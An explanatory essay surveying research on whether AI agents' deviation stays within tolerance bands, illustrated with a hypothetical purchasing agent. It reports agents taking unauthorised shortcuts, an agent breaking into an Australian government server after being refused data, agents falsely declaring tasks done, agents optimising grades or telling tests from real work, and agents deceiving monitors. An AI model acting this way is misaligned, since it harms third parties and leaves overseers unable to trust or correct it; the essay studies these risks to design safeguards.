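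*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that when models answered multiple-choice questions with wrong answers already in the context, more than 75% of their wrong choices repeated one of those answers. The planted answers were chosen at random, so the repeats were not just mistakes the models would have made anyway. Models became more susceptible as the number of planted mistakes increased. This supports the idea that errors reinforce themselves, but it does not show that κ itself rises, which would produce a threshold between recovery and escape. A constant κ would also produce more new errors when there are more old ones.

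### What helps an agent recover

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) show in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* that removing harmful errors from an agent's context can make its work worse. They stopped agents partway through a planning task, after each had saved a wrong value. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued from 319 such points for up to 24 steps, with different versions of the history. The researchers measured recovery as the share of the next few unfinished items that had the right value at the end.

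A note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value raised recovery to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length. In another version, the researchers edited the history to show that the agent had already saved the correct value, although the wrong value was still in place. Recovery fell to 44%, compared with 50% for the unedited history. The edited history gave the right value but also implied that nothing was left to fix. Most continuations used all 24 steps, so some might have recovered with more steps.

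The same paper tested false confirmations and false failure messages in simulated everyday apps. When an action had not taken effect, agents completed 45% of tasks if the record showed the failure and 28% if it falsely showed success. When the action had taken effect, they completed 49% with a true confirmation and 38% with a false failure message. If a compaction summary wrongly records that the purchasing agent has cancelled an overpriced order, the agent has little reason to check the order again.

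Agents also produce such records without anyone editing them. In the runs that supplied the stopping points, agents declared 1,074 tasks finished. Of these, 393 (37%) still contained a wrong value that the agent's tool had confirmed as saved.

How often agents recover unaided varies a lot between studies. *ReflectPO* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on two sets of multi-turn tool tasks. Errors occurred in 79% of runs on one set and 96% on the other. According to a judge model, the agent later corrected 19% of its faulty steps, and it corrected every error in 14% of the runs that had any. *When to Intervene?* (2026) looked at errors that followed an earlier recovery in the same run. Agents recovered from 57% of these errors, and from 76% when both errors were of the same type. The paper suggests that agents reuse what worked before, but some types of error may simply be easier to fix.

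Such percentages cannot be used as the correction rate γ. In the recursion, a correction rate of 0.2 eventually removes practically all of every error. But if an agent never corrects some of its errors, they accumulate, and deviation has no residual level. Suppose the purchasing agent adds 0.02 of new error a week and eventually corrects 57% of it. If nothing else removes the rest, it adds up to about 0.45 over a year. Deviation stays bounded only if the company finds the errors that the agent misses or those errors expire by themselves.

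### Tests that count only the first breach

Agents can also exceed their permissions when nobody pressures or attacks them. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 648 tasks, each with a legitimate way to finish and a tempting shortcut. For example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email might search a manager's mailbox for extra details. Across 13 models, the share of runs with at least one unauthorised action ranged from 3% to 61%, and was 57% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

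Models that completed more tasks generally broke the limits more often, but the selection of tasks complicates the comparison. The researchers kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took a planned shortcut. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of the two models in those trials, broke the limits at the highest rate in the main test. Cao and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents break limits in ordinary use.

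Each task was run four times. For the three models with the highest breach rates, tasks that led to a breach at least once did so in 83% to 86% of runs on average. If every task had carried the same 57% risk for Claude Sonnet 4.6, about 97% of tasks would have led to a breach at least once across the four runs, but only 66% did. Some tasks therefore lead to a breach nearly every time, while others rarely do.

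A company can use this to look for the kinds of purchase that cause trouble and put checks on them. But the four attempts were separate runs, so they can't show whether one breach makes another more likely later in the same run. The main score can't show recovery either, because a single forbidden action marks the whole run as a failure.

A low score can also mean that the agent did very little. When Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had to plan first and then carry out the plan, its breach rate fell from 61% to 8%, but among the runs without a breach, the share that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%. The purchasing agent could also score zero deviation by placing no orders, so the company should measure completed work alongside deviation.

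*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* has far more runs (84,540) but uses a very narrow task. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward and end the run, or wait for a larger one at the end. The study tested eight models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.1-8B. The agent took the small reward in about one run in six. The rules allowed this, so these runs show impatience rather than rule-breaking.

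Agents gave in at the first step in 6.2% of runs, and at an average rate of about 0.7% per step after that. As with METR's data, part of this fall could come from mixing different groups, because the runs covered eight models and 64 sets of conditions. For example, telling the agent to act as a child rather than an adult multiplied its odds of giving in by 8.65. The pattern also differed between models. The risk was nearly flat for GPT-4o mini, while Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral Small gave in both early and late.

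Some agents can therefore become less reliable after a good start, even within 20 steps. Every run ended at the first failure, so the experiment has no data on whether an agent that gave in once would have returned to waiting.

### Contract sessions and simulated workflows

Bhardwaj's contract experiments are more relevant to whether deviation settles, because they tracked a deviation score over several turns. GPT-4o mini judged each response from a simulated financial adviser against 12 rules. The first experiment used sessions of six turns, and another used sessions of 12 turns for four of the models.

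| Model | Average score, 6 turns | Average score, 12 turns | Highest score, 12 turns | Soft violations, 6 turns | Soft violations, 12 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.084 | 0.109 | 0.169 | 6.1 | 15.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.117 | 0.180 | 0.253 | 6.5 | 18.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.073 | 0.069 | 0.144 | 5.2 | 9.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.154 | 0.198 | 0.264 | 6.8 | 19.3 |

Doubling the session length raised the average scores of three of the four models. The averages would have barely changed if the scores had settled within the first few turns. The number of violations more than doubled for the same three models, which suggests that they broke rules more often in the second half. Bhardwaj, however, takes the number of violations to be roughly proportional to session length, as it would be in a settled process.

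The paper's summary gives 0.27 as a limit on the settled level. This appears to come from the highest score in the 12-turn sessions, 0.264, which was reached while scores were still rising. The sessions are too short to tell whether scores would soon have levelled off or kept rising. By the paper's count, GPT-5.2 recovered from every soft violation, yet its score doubled in the last four turns, so that count is a poor measure of whether the agent is returning to its band.

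In another experiment, Bhardwaj inserted a hostile or contradictory message at turn 3. Afterwards, agents kept at least 91% of hard rules on average for every model and type of message. Disrupting an agent once and then observing it is a good way to study recovery, but Bhardwaj measured compliance only up to turn 6.

Bhardwaj cites *Agent Drift* as establishing that agents degrade over long interactions. *Agent Drift* reports that task success fell by 42%, from 87.3% to 50.6%, and that drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. Like the stability scores mentioned earlier, both figures come from 847 simulated workflows, not from deployed agents.

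The comparison is also partly circular. The paper sorted the simulated systems into stable and drifting groups by a score that includes how often people had to intervene, then reported that the drifting group needed three times as many interventions. The claim that the paper's remedies reduce drift by up to 81.5% comes from the same simulation.

### Does deviation settle?

The studies with real models differ in how long they ran and in whether their measures could have shown a recovery at all.

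| Study | Longest run | Could the measure show recovery? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arike and colleagues | 74 steps | Only partly | Deviation grew with the length of the temporary goal |
| Menon and colleagues | 52 steps, including the takeover | Yes | Newer models mostly stayed near zero from a clean start, but only some recovered from a bad one |
| Sinha and colleagues | About 100 turns in the tests of planted errors | Yes | Past errors caused new ones, except in Qwen3 reasoning models |
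| Pakhomov and colleagues | 24 steps after the error | Yes | Agents recovered partly, depending on the record |
| Cao and colleagues | One task | No | Some tasks led to a breach in most runs |
| *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* | 20 steps | No | The first failure ended the run |
| Bhardwaj | 12 turns | Yes | Scores were still rising at the end |

GPT-5.1 in the fund simulation is the best example of bounded deviation. Its deviation stayed near zero from a clean start and returned there after it took over a bad portfolio. Qwen3-235B also stayed near zero from a clean start, but it did not recover after taking over a bad portfolio. A company that wants evidence of ultimate boundedness therefore has to test agents from bad starting points, because an agent that behaves well from a good start may still have a very small region of attraction.

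A single average level may also be the wrong description. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, finds that runs may either go well or fail catastrophically, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which. Similarly, when Menon and colleagues reversed the goal, agents almost always followed one goal completely rather than mixing the two. If runs divide in this way, a tolerance band around the average would describe almost none of them.

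The runs are also short compared with the purchasing agent's year. If that agent places 40 orders a week and each order is a step, 52 steps take less than a week and a half. At a weekly correction rate of 0.2, its deviation would move only about a quarter of the way to its residual level in that time.

Simulated time can make a test seem longer than it is. Thirty quarters in the fund simulation represent seven and a half years, but the longest of Arike and colleagues' runs was little more than 100,000 tokens. A run of that length can fit in a single context, so it may not test whether an agent keeps its rules through the many compactions that a real year would involve.

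The original Vending-Bench was the predecessor of the year-long business simulation mentioned earlier. According to Menon and colleagues, it showed that even capable models can fail catastrophically over more than 20 million tokens, about 200 times the length of the longest fund runs. Those results date from early 2025, and newer models may well do better, but the good results from 30-step tests are not enough to show that they would.

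## Closeness in behaviour, in values and in outcomes

The fund experiments scored agents by what they bought, and the purchasing agent's deviation counts bad orders, so both measure distance between actions. The company also cares how those orders affect its business, and it may care whether the agent has the same goals as its buyers. An agent can be close to what the company intends in one of these respects and far from it in another.

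### Three distances

Suppose an experienced buyer and an agent separately handle the same 1,000 purchase requests. Their distance in actions is the share of requests on which they place different orders. Their distance in outcomes is the difference, in euros, in how well off the company ends up. Their distance in goals is the average gap between the scores, from 0 to 1, that each would give to a long list of possible results. This last distance would be hard to measure in a real agent, but it is clear enough for hypothetical ones.

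| Agent | Distance in actions | Distance in goals | Distance in outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the same goods at the same prices from other approved suppliers | 100% | None | None |
| Copies the buyer, except that it misjudges one supplier and loses a €400,000 prepayment | 0.1% | None | €400,000 |
| Wants only good grades from reviewers, who check every order thoroughly | None | Large | None while the reviews stay thorough |
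| Agrees with the buyer about 499 of 500 suppliers, but rates a fraudulent one best | Nearly 100% | Small | Nearly the whole budget |

To turn a bound on actions into a bound on outcomes, the company needs to know how much harm one action can do. If no order can cost it more than €5,000, one different order in 1,000 costs at most €5,000, provided that mistakes don't make later mistakes worse. That condition fails in Simchowitz and colleagues' robot-control tasks, where small errors in actions grew exponentially.

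It is harder to infer an agent's goals from its actions. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) cites an earlier proof that behaviour alone does not reveal the preferences of an irrational agent. For example, an agent that keeps overpaying one supplier might favour that supplier or might be bad at comparing prices.

### How a small error in values can cause a large loss

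The fraudulent supplier in the table is a small case of an old worry about AI. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future would contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values in detail. In one of the essay's examples, a mind with almost all human values but no dislike of repetition might spend the rest of time replaying one highly optimised experience. Yudkowsky claimed that more than one value is essential in this way, but not that every value is. The essay leaves most of the supporting argument to other posts, so its examples illustrate the claim but don't prove it.

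Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a version of it in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the agent's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the agent can raise the attributes in its objective only by lowering others. The theorem has two main conditions. Changing the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. Under these conditions, optimising any fixed, incomplete objective eventually pushes people's welfare below any chosen level.

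Suppose the company cares about savings and quality but tells its agent only about savings. The agent makes the harmless savings first, so saving s thousand euros costs the company s²/20 thousand in faulty goods. The net benefit, s − s²/20, peaks at €5,000 when the agent has saved €10,000. It falls to zero at €20,000 and becomes a loss of €15,000 at €30,000, even though the savings the agent measures keep rising throughout.

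Listing everything that matters doesn't fully solve this. Cross and colleagues consider a restaurant agent that, like its owners, cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If it gives meals much more weight than the owners do, it may serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

They also study agents whose values agree with people's almost everywhere. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches, which together have four possible settings. People score three of the settings 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and give 0 to the fourth, which makes two trains crash. The agent scores the safe settings the same way but gives the crash a 1. The more strongly it optimises, the more likely a crash becomes. With 20 such switches there are 1,048,576 settings, and a test of 1,000 random ones would miss a single wrong score 99.9% of the time.

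The result is stronger when the possible states of the world vary continuously. Suppose training guarantees that the agent's values differ from people's by more than a small tolerance in only a small share of cases. Cross and colleagues prove that, however small the tolerance and the share, some values that meet this guarantee lead to the worst possible outcome under unlimited optimisation. They construct such values by adding a very thin spike to the human values at the state people like least.

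### Average error and error everywhere

All of these cases need the agent's values to be badly wrong somewhere. Write f for the company's score of a result and g for the agent's, and suppose they never differ by more than ε. Let x_f be the result the company likes best and x_g the one the agent likes best. Then

f(x_g) ≥ g(x_g) − ε ≥ g(x_f) − ε ≥ f(x_f) − 2ε.

The outer steps use the limit on the difference, and the middle step holds because the agent scores x_g at least as high as x_f. The company's regret, the value it loses compared with the best possible choice, is therefore at most 2ε. If the two scores never differ by more than 0.02, the company loses at most 0.04, even when the agent optimises its own values perfectly.

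A small average error gives no such protection. Suppose one in 10,000 possible orders is disastrous and has a true score of 0, but the agent gives it a score of 1. The agent scores every other order correctly, and all those scores are below 1. The average error is only 0.0001. The next table shows what happens if the agent draws some number of orders at random and places the one it scores highest.

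| Orders examined | Chance of placing the disastrous one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

The agent's values are the same in every row. A small average error is harmless if the agent barely searches but disastrous if it searches thoroughly. A more capable agent can therefore do more harm with the same goals, because it can consider more options.

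The company can limit the search with a quantilizer, which caps how much more likely the disastrous order is than it would be with human buyers. Cross and colleagues recommend research on such designs because they doubt that training alone can rule out every dangerous error.

Cross and colleagues prove that dangerous values can pass the tests, but they don't show how often training would produce such values. They acknowledge this, and describe the spike in their proof as not particularly natural. They expect the most natural values that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating the risk would require knowing which values training tends to produce, which their model leaves out.

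In ordinary work, small differences in values may also matter little. An agent with a slightly wrong idea of good value for money will probably buy much the same paper as an experienced buyer. The difference could matter if the agent can also redesign products, negotiate exclusive contracts or choose from millions of suppliers, because some of those options may be very different from anything the company considered when it described its goals.

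### Correction during the run

The theorem about incomplete objectives assumes that nobody changes the objective once the agent starts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider agents that people can stop or redirect at regular intervals. This isn't enough on its own, because if an agent can destroy any amount of quality for a tiny saving, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

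They get a better result by assuming that the agent is efficient, meaning that it gives up an omitted attribute only to gain more of one in its objective. At each review, people put the attributes that currently matter most, relative to the resources they require, into the objective. Every step then makes people better off, as long as the agent can't change the world much between reviews. This improvement is guaranteed only until another attribute matters just as much and the objective has no room for it.

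In the savings example, this happens at €10,000, where another euro of savings lowers quality by a euro's worth. Suppose the agent saves €1,000 a week and the company reviews its objective every four weeks. In the worst case, the agent goes €4,000 past the best point, and the net benefit is €4,200 instead of €5,000. An agent five times as fast could go €20,000 past it, which would turn the benefit into a loss of €15,000, so a faster agent needs more frequent reviews.

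Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is an agent that leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. Its gains are then real, but it has to avoid affecting presumably many things that nobody has told it about. Combining this remedy with regular reviews leads to the best possible outcome in their model.

Reviews limit errors in the objective, just as the correction rate limits errors in orders. They require people who can see the whole state of the business, including the attributes they left out of the objective, and who know which attributes matter most. They also require an agent that doesn't interfere when people change its objective.

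### Does a corrigible agent correct its own errors?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses "corrigible" broadly, to describe an agent that helps people find and fix its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he argued that such an agent doesn't need exactly the right values to begin with. Even if it knows its overseers' preferences only roughly, it knows that they would want it to understand them better. It should therefore help them correct it, and should design successors that are closer to what they want.

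Christiano compared corrigibility to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of on a balance beam. After a small slip, the walker ends up back on the path, and only a jump to a different part of the landscape is serious. In control theory terms, corrigibility would have a broad region of attraction.

A small model shows how much depends on the word "broad". Let E be the distance between the agent's goals and the company's, from 0 to 1, and suppose the agent helps less with correction as this distance grows:

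Eₜ₊₁ = Eₜ − 0.2(1 − Eₜ/c)Eₜ + ν.

Here c is the distance at which the agent stops helping with correction, and ν is the new error in its goals at each step. With c = 1 and ν = 0.02, the distance settles at about 0.11 from any start below 0.89. With c = 0.3, correction can remove at most 0.015 per step, which is less than the new error, so the agent leaves the region from any starting point. An agent could be willing to accept correction at first and still escape, because its willingness fades too quickly as the distance grows.

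Christiano's argument concerns agents that accept correction because their overseers want them to. An agent could instead accept correction because it happens to serve the agent's own long-term aims, but Christiano warned that this kind of cooperation could break down completely after a slight divergence in values, which corresponds to a c close to zero.

Christiano said the argument was not at all formal, and accepted that some small changes to an agent would take it out of the region. A system that learns corrigibility from data can also fail in unfamiliar situations, and corrigibility does not protect against that. Harms (2024), in *0. CAST*, defended a similar region of attraction but disagreed about how to reach it. Harms proposed making corrigibility the agent's only goal, and did not expect it to emerge from training an agent to satisfy people's immediate preferences.

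*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* objects that people can correct only the faults they can find. It compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test a new kind of cargo ship only on a lake. They can fix every leak that appears there, but the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. To prepare for that, they need a theory of how those conditions differ from the lake's. The equivalent for AI might be an agent that has run ten large research projects, learned from them and helped redesign itself. According to the essay, AI developers lack a theory for predicting which faults might then appear.

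Suppose half of the new error in the agent's goals shows up in tests. With a correction rate of 0.2 and 0.01 of new visible error per step, the visible part settles at 0.05. The hidden part, which nobody corrects, grows by 0.01 per step and reaches 0.52 after 52 steps. The company would see the measured distance settle within a narrow band. If the hidden error came entirely from the original training, it would stay constant instead of growing, but correction still wouldn't reduce it.

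An agent that is willing to report its faults may not help much in finding the hidden ones. The essay argues that an agent may not know beforehand that long reflection or very different circumstances would change its mind about its goals, so it has nothing to report. Better tools for inspecting a model's internal workings could find some of these faults before they affect behaviour. According to the essay, this would improve the odds, but the benefit would probably run out quickly.

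The essay's conclusion, that development by trial and correction is almost certain to fail, rests on a rough personal estimate of how many undetectable faults are plausible. The essay notes that someone who looks for such faults may overestimate their number. Even so, the objection weakens Christiano's claim considerably, because a region of attraction that developers have mapped under test conditions may be much narrower under other conditions. The problem is probably smaller for a purchasing agent that does the same kind of work every year than for an agent that helps design its successors, because the purchasing agent's conditions change less.

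### A band around the wrong centre

Correction pulls an agent toward the company's chosen reference, which may be wrong. Suppose the reference is a record of past orders by buyers who paid 12% above the market price. An agent that stays within two percentage points of them pays between 10% and 14% too much. A higher correction rate would only bring it closer to 12%. In general, if the reference is a distance c from what the company wants and the agent stays within b of the reference, the agent is between c − b and c + b from what the company wants. The company can find c only by comparing the reference with something independent, such as current market prices.

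A language model may also have its own centre. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with either a copy of themselves or a different model. They converted each response into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and compared where the conversations ended. When a model talked to a copy of itself, the conversations started in a shared region and then moved to an area typical of that model. This also happened when neither side had to defend a position, and some repeated runs ended in similar places.

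Part of the numerical evidence that the areas are separate is weak. Ko and Geiping divide the average squared distance between one model's final responses and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own responses. They treat any score above 1 as separation, and every model scores between 1.50 and 4.08. But the squared distance between two groups includes the spread of both, so even two identical groups would score 2, and four of the published scores are below that. The repeated runs are better evidence, although they cover only some of the models.

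When different models talked to each other, their final responses were on average 24% closer together than when each talked to a copy of itself. Ko and Geiping also measured how far each model moved toward where its partner would have ended up alone. On average, Claude Haiku moved 27% of the way and GPT-4.1 nano moved 67%. Ko and Geiping conclude that some models influence their partners far more than others.

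These percentages are also hard to interpret, because three unrelated points in a space with hundreds of dimensions are usually about equally far apart. A response unrelated to either model's usual endpoint would therefore appear to have moved 50% of the way toward the partner. The clearest sign of influence is in the text. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and according to a judge model, its partners did so more with Haiku than with copies of themselves.

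The study measured what models said in debates, so it doesn't show that their goals or the results of their work settle in the same way. It does give the company a reason to remeasure the centre of the band whenever it changes the model, and to test its agent with the kinds of agent that suppliers use, because even when an agent settles reliably, the point where it settles may depend on its model or its partner.

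### When selection moves the centre

In a population of agents, the centre can also move because some agents gain more resources than others. Qian (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Value*, models a population in which overseers pull each agent's goal toward a target k*, while agents that gain more resources get more influence. If k̄ is the average goal, weighted by resources, it changes at the rate

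k̄′ = −γ(k̄ − k*) + Vg.

V measures how much the agents' goals differ, g measures how much the environment rewards a change in goals, and γ is again the strength of correction. The average stops moving at a distance from the target of

‖Vg‖/γ.

This has the same form as the residual level ν/γ, with selection as the source of new error. Suppose a company wants its many purchasing agents to give savings a weight of 0.5, and their weights have a variance of 0.04. The company gives bigger budgets to agents that save more, so an agent's budget grows five percentage points faster per week for each additional 0.1 of weight, which makes g 0.5. At γ = 0.2, the average weight settles at 0.5 + 0.04 × 0.5/0.2 = 0.6, even though only correction changes any individual agent's goals.

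Qian argues that overseers should change the incentives before they strengthen oversight. If the company stops rewarding savings above the intended weight, g becomes zero and the residual disappears, whereas no finite γ removes it. For partial changes, neither approach is better under the formula, because halving g has the same effect as doubling γ.

Qian then tested, in a population of agents built on Claude Opus 4.8, whether the residual scales as the formula predicts. Qian found no domain where the law applied. The theory applies only if the agents' goals stay different from one another, but in all 72 runs the differences fell below the minimum Qian had set in advance. Populations gathered around a few states, and changes in incentives or correction had either no effect or, at certain thresholds, a sudden, large one. Near one threshold, weakening the reward for the wrong goal brought every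 run to the target, while strengthening correction did nothing. Qian reports this as an exploratory observation.

The formula gives a residual of zero when there are no differences between agents, so it can't explain why some of these populations stayed away from the target. Qian now treats it only as a mathematical result. A company therefore shouldn't use it to calculate a tolerance band for a group of agents, though the idea that rewards can work against correction may still hold.

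### Random and directed error

An error is random if it doesn't depend on what the agent would gain from it, and directed if it serves an aim. Suppose the agent gets the price wrong by €10 on each of 1,000 orders. If it is equally likely to overpay or underpay each time, independently of the other orders, the total error has a standard deviation of about €316. If it always errs in favour of the same supplier, that supplier gains €10,000. The average size of the error is €10 in both cases.

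Directed errors can also be concentrated in particular situations. An agent might choose suppliers properly except on orders above €50,000, where it always favours one of them. If one order in 1,000 is that large, the average deviation is 0.001. If the company builds a warehouse the next year and half of its orders are above €50,000, the deviation rises to 0.5. An agent that made random mistakes on one order in 1,000, regardless of order size, would still have a deviation of 0.001.

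If no situation is more than C times as common in real work as in the test, and the agent behaves the same way in the same situation, its average deviation in real work is at most C times the test average. In the warehouse example, C is 500, so the limit is 0.5. No finite C works if real work includes a situation that never came up in the test. The same is true if the agent can tell a test from real work, because then every real order is a situation the test did not include.

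The certificates and confidence limits described earlier depend on the same condition, so they don't cover runs in which an aim that had no effect during the test begins to have one. The bell curve doesn't cover these runs either, because an agent with an aim, like an outside attacker, can push steadily in one direction.

Training can produce directed errors without anyone intending it. An agent whose goal is to buy well and one whose goal is to get good grades earn the same reward as long as the grades are accurate, so the reward doesn't favour either. The essay on the corrigibility basin adds that the easiest way to remove a bad behaviour is to train the model on examples of it. The behaviour then disappears from the tests, but developers may not know whether they have removed its cause or taught the model to pass.

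More runs of the same kind would not settle this. Tests in which the best purchase is not the one that would get the best grade are more informative. For example, the company could later find out which goods failed and compare this with the grades the orders received. Where a program can check an action before it takes effect, the protection doesn't depend on the agent's aims. For matters of judgement, the company can only limit how much money depends on any one decision and on any series of decisions that favour the same party.

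## Deciding which deviations to tolerate and how wide the band may be

Limiting the money behind each decision makes a single mistake affordable, but the company still has to decide which mistakes to accept and how many. A deviation should get a tolerance band only if someone can undo it or if it is small enough to treat as an ordinary cost. The company must also be able to bear the combined cost of these deviations over the whole run.

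### Deviations that cannot be undone

Correcting an agent changes what it does next but doesn't always repair what it has already done. In *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026) separate an agent's reads, which leave outside systems unchanged, from its writes, which alter them. They call a write irreversible if, at the time of recovery, the agent has no operation that can restore the state just before the write using only the information it has then.

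Under this definition, reversibility depends on timing and records. If a supplier accepts cancellations for five days, the agent can undo an overpriced order the day it places it but not a week later, so a two-week recovery window is too long for such orders. If the agent overwrites a supplier's bank details without keeping a copy, it can't restore them, though a colleague with an old invoice could.

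El Hamraoui and colleagues match the recovery to the damage. If the agent only read things and the cause was a one-off error, rolling the conversation back to a point before the mistake is enough. If the cause remains, such as a malicious document in the mailbox, the agent also needs a note about what happened, or it may be misled by the same document again. After even one irreversible write, a person has to take over.

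To find out which case applies, a small language model works backwards through the agent's record from the step that a separate detector flags as the likely start of the trouble. It lists the writes that went through, checks the software's documentation to see which have an inverse, and stops after several consecutive steps that fit the task. The current version doesn't undo anything outside the conversation, and calls a person after any write.

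Taken literally, the definition is too strict for deciding which deviations get a band. If cancelling an order costs €10, the cancellation doesn't restore the earlier state, but no company would forbid the order for that reason. Small losses of money should count as running costs.

The definition is also too narrow, because it leaves out reads. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) after its models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the main incident from documents tabled in parliament. On 19 June, an internal agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one health agency and turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server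 without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records.

In that account, the agent wrote only the test file, and deleting it would restore the server. If the agent had not written that file, the recovery procedure would have rolled back the conversation and let the agent carry on, even though it had just read a government server's internal files, a disclosure nobody can undo.

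Later good behaviour doesn't cancel the intrusion either. OpenAI found it in a review of billions of evaluation and training runs, and one intrusion barely changes an average over so many. The agent also had no control over the recovery. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August but didn't email the responsible agency until 10 September, 83 days after the event. The agency took almost 36 hours to notice the email and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that the prime minister called the incident "obviously unacceptable".

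Actions like this need a check before they happen. If no program can recognise the bad ones, the company can sometimes make the action reversible for a while. For example, it could hold every payment to a new bank account for three days, so that someone has time to phone the supplier.

### Deviations that add up

Suppose an agent may overspend by up to $10 a day, and it overspends by $5 every day. It never leaves the band, but after 1,000 days it has overspent by $5,000, so the company also needs a limit on total overspending. With a cap of $1,000, someone would have to step in after 200 days.

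The cap fails if the total resets too often. The overspend comes to $455 in a 91-day quarter, so a total that reset every quarter would never reach $1,000, and the company would keep losing about $1,800 a year. The total must also cover every copy of the agent, because a thousand copies that each overspend by $5 lose $5,000 in one day while all staying within their bands.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, propose a cap on harmful work that nobody has checked. They write alignment as τ, a number from 0 to 1, the share of the agents' work that people can verify as s, and the amount of work as A. The amount of misaligned, unverified work is then

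(1 − τ)(1 − s)A.

If a group of agents places 1,000 orders a week with τ = 0.75, and people verify 60% of them, the result is 0.25 × 0.4 × 1,000, or 100 orders a week. Under a cap of 50, the agents could place only 500 orders a week unless alignment or verification improved.

Multiplying the two shares assumes that unverified orders are no worse than the others. If people verify the easy orders and leave the difficult ones, 100 is too low. The cap also has the same weakness as the $10 band, because it limits the weekly flow but not the total. At 50 orders a week, 2,600 accumulate in a year. Catalini and colleagues describe unverified work as a hidden debt, and the accumulated total needs a limit too.

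The next table applies both considerations to the purchasing agent.

| Deviation | Can the company undo it? | Does it add up? | Suitable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper stock is two boxes short | Yes, with the next delivery | No | Band |
| An order is overpriced | Yes, for five days | Yes, if nobody cancels | Band, total and a recovery window under five days |
| Each delivery costs €3 too much | Rarely worth the effort | Yes | Total |
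| The agent sends confidential prices to a competitor | No | One case is enough | Check before sending |
| The agent pays a fraudster | Rarely | One case may be enough | Hold the payment until a person approves it |

### From acceptable harm to a width

For overpriced or unsuitable orders, the company can set the limit from the loss it can absorb. Suppose a bad open order costs it €100 a week on average, through overpayment, returns and delays. With 100 orders open, the weekly loss is €10,000 times the deviation. If the company can absorb €2,200 a week, the deviation must not exceed 0.22.

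This limit applies to the true deviation, but the company sees only an estimate. So the band has to end below the limit, low enough that a bad week is unlikely to look acceptable. The table shows how well a band ending at 0.15 works when buyers grade a random sample of the 100 open orders.

| Orders graded | Chance that a true deviation of 0.22 looks acceptable | Chance that a true deviation of 0.10 raises an alarm |
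|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% | 11% |
| 50 | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

The gap between 0.15 and 0.22 is a reasonable margin with 50 graded orders, but with 20, the company would miss almost a third of the weeks it most needs to catch.

The margin also has to cover how much the deviation can grow before reviewers act. If it can rise by 0.01 a week and reviewers need two weeks, the band should end at 0.13. A true deviation of 0.10 would then raise an alarm in 16% of weeks, even with 50 graded orders.

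Marín and Chaudhary build a similar margin into each decision. Their system allows an action only if

S ≥ B + ε,

where S is the agent's estimated capacity to act correctly, B is an estimated upper bound on the risk that the system can't observe directly, and ε is a safety margin. B has three parts: recent changes in behaviour, unequal treatment of different groups, and sequences of actions that look harmless one at a time. The less the system knows, the larger B should be, and the fewer actions it allows. But B is itself an estimate, and Marín and Chaudhary accept that their three parts may miss some kinds of failure, including certain forms of deception. An agent that deceives its monitor could make B look small exactly when it should be large.

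The band's outer limit must also be above the residual level of 0.10. If the company could absorb only €1,200 a week, the outer limit would be 0.12, which would leave almost no room for measurement error. The company would then have to lower the residual level first or keep the work with its buyers.

### What a narrower band costs

Catalini and colleagues treat alignment as something that people have to maintain. In their model, oversight T repairs the misaligned part of the agents' behaviour, while a "drift pressure" p erodes the aligned part:

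τ′ = (1 − τ)T − τp.

The pressure grows with the gap between what agents can do and what people can verify. Alignment stops changing when repair and erosion are equal, which happens at

τ* = T/(T + p).

With oversight of 0.3 and drift pressure of 0.1, alignment settles at 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Doubling oversight to 0.6 raises alignment to about 0.86 and cuts the misaligned part from 0.25 to 0.14, a reduction of less than half. Halving the misaligned part would require oversight of 0.7. Oversight is a share of people's time and can't exceed 1, so at this drift pressure alignment never settles above 0.91. With no oversight, alignment would halve about every seven units of time.

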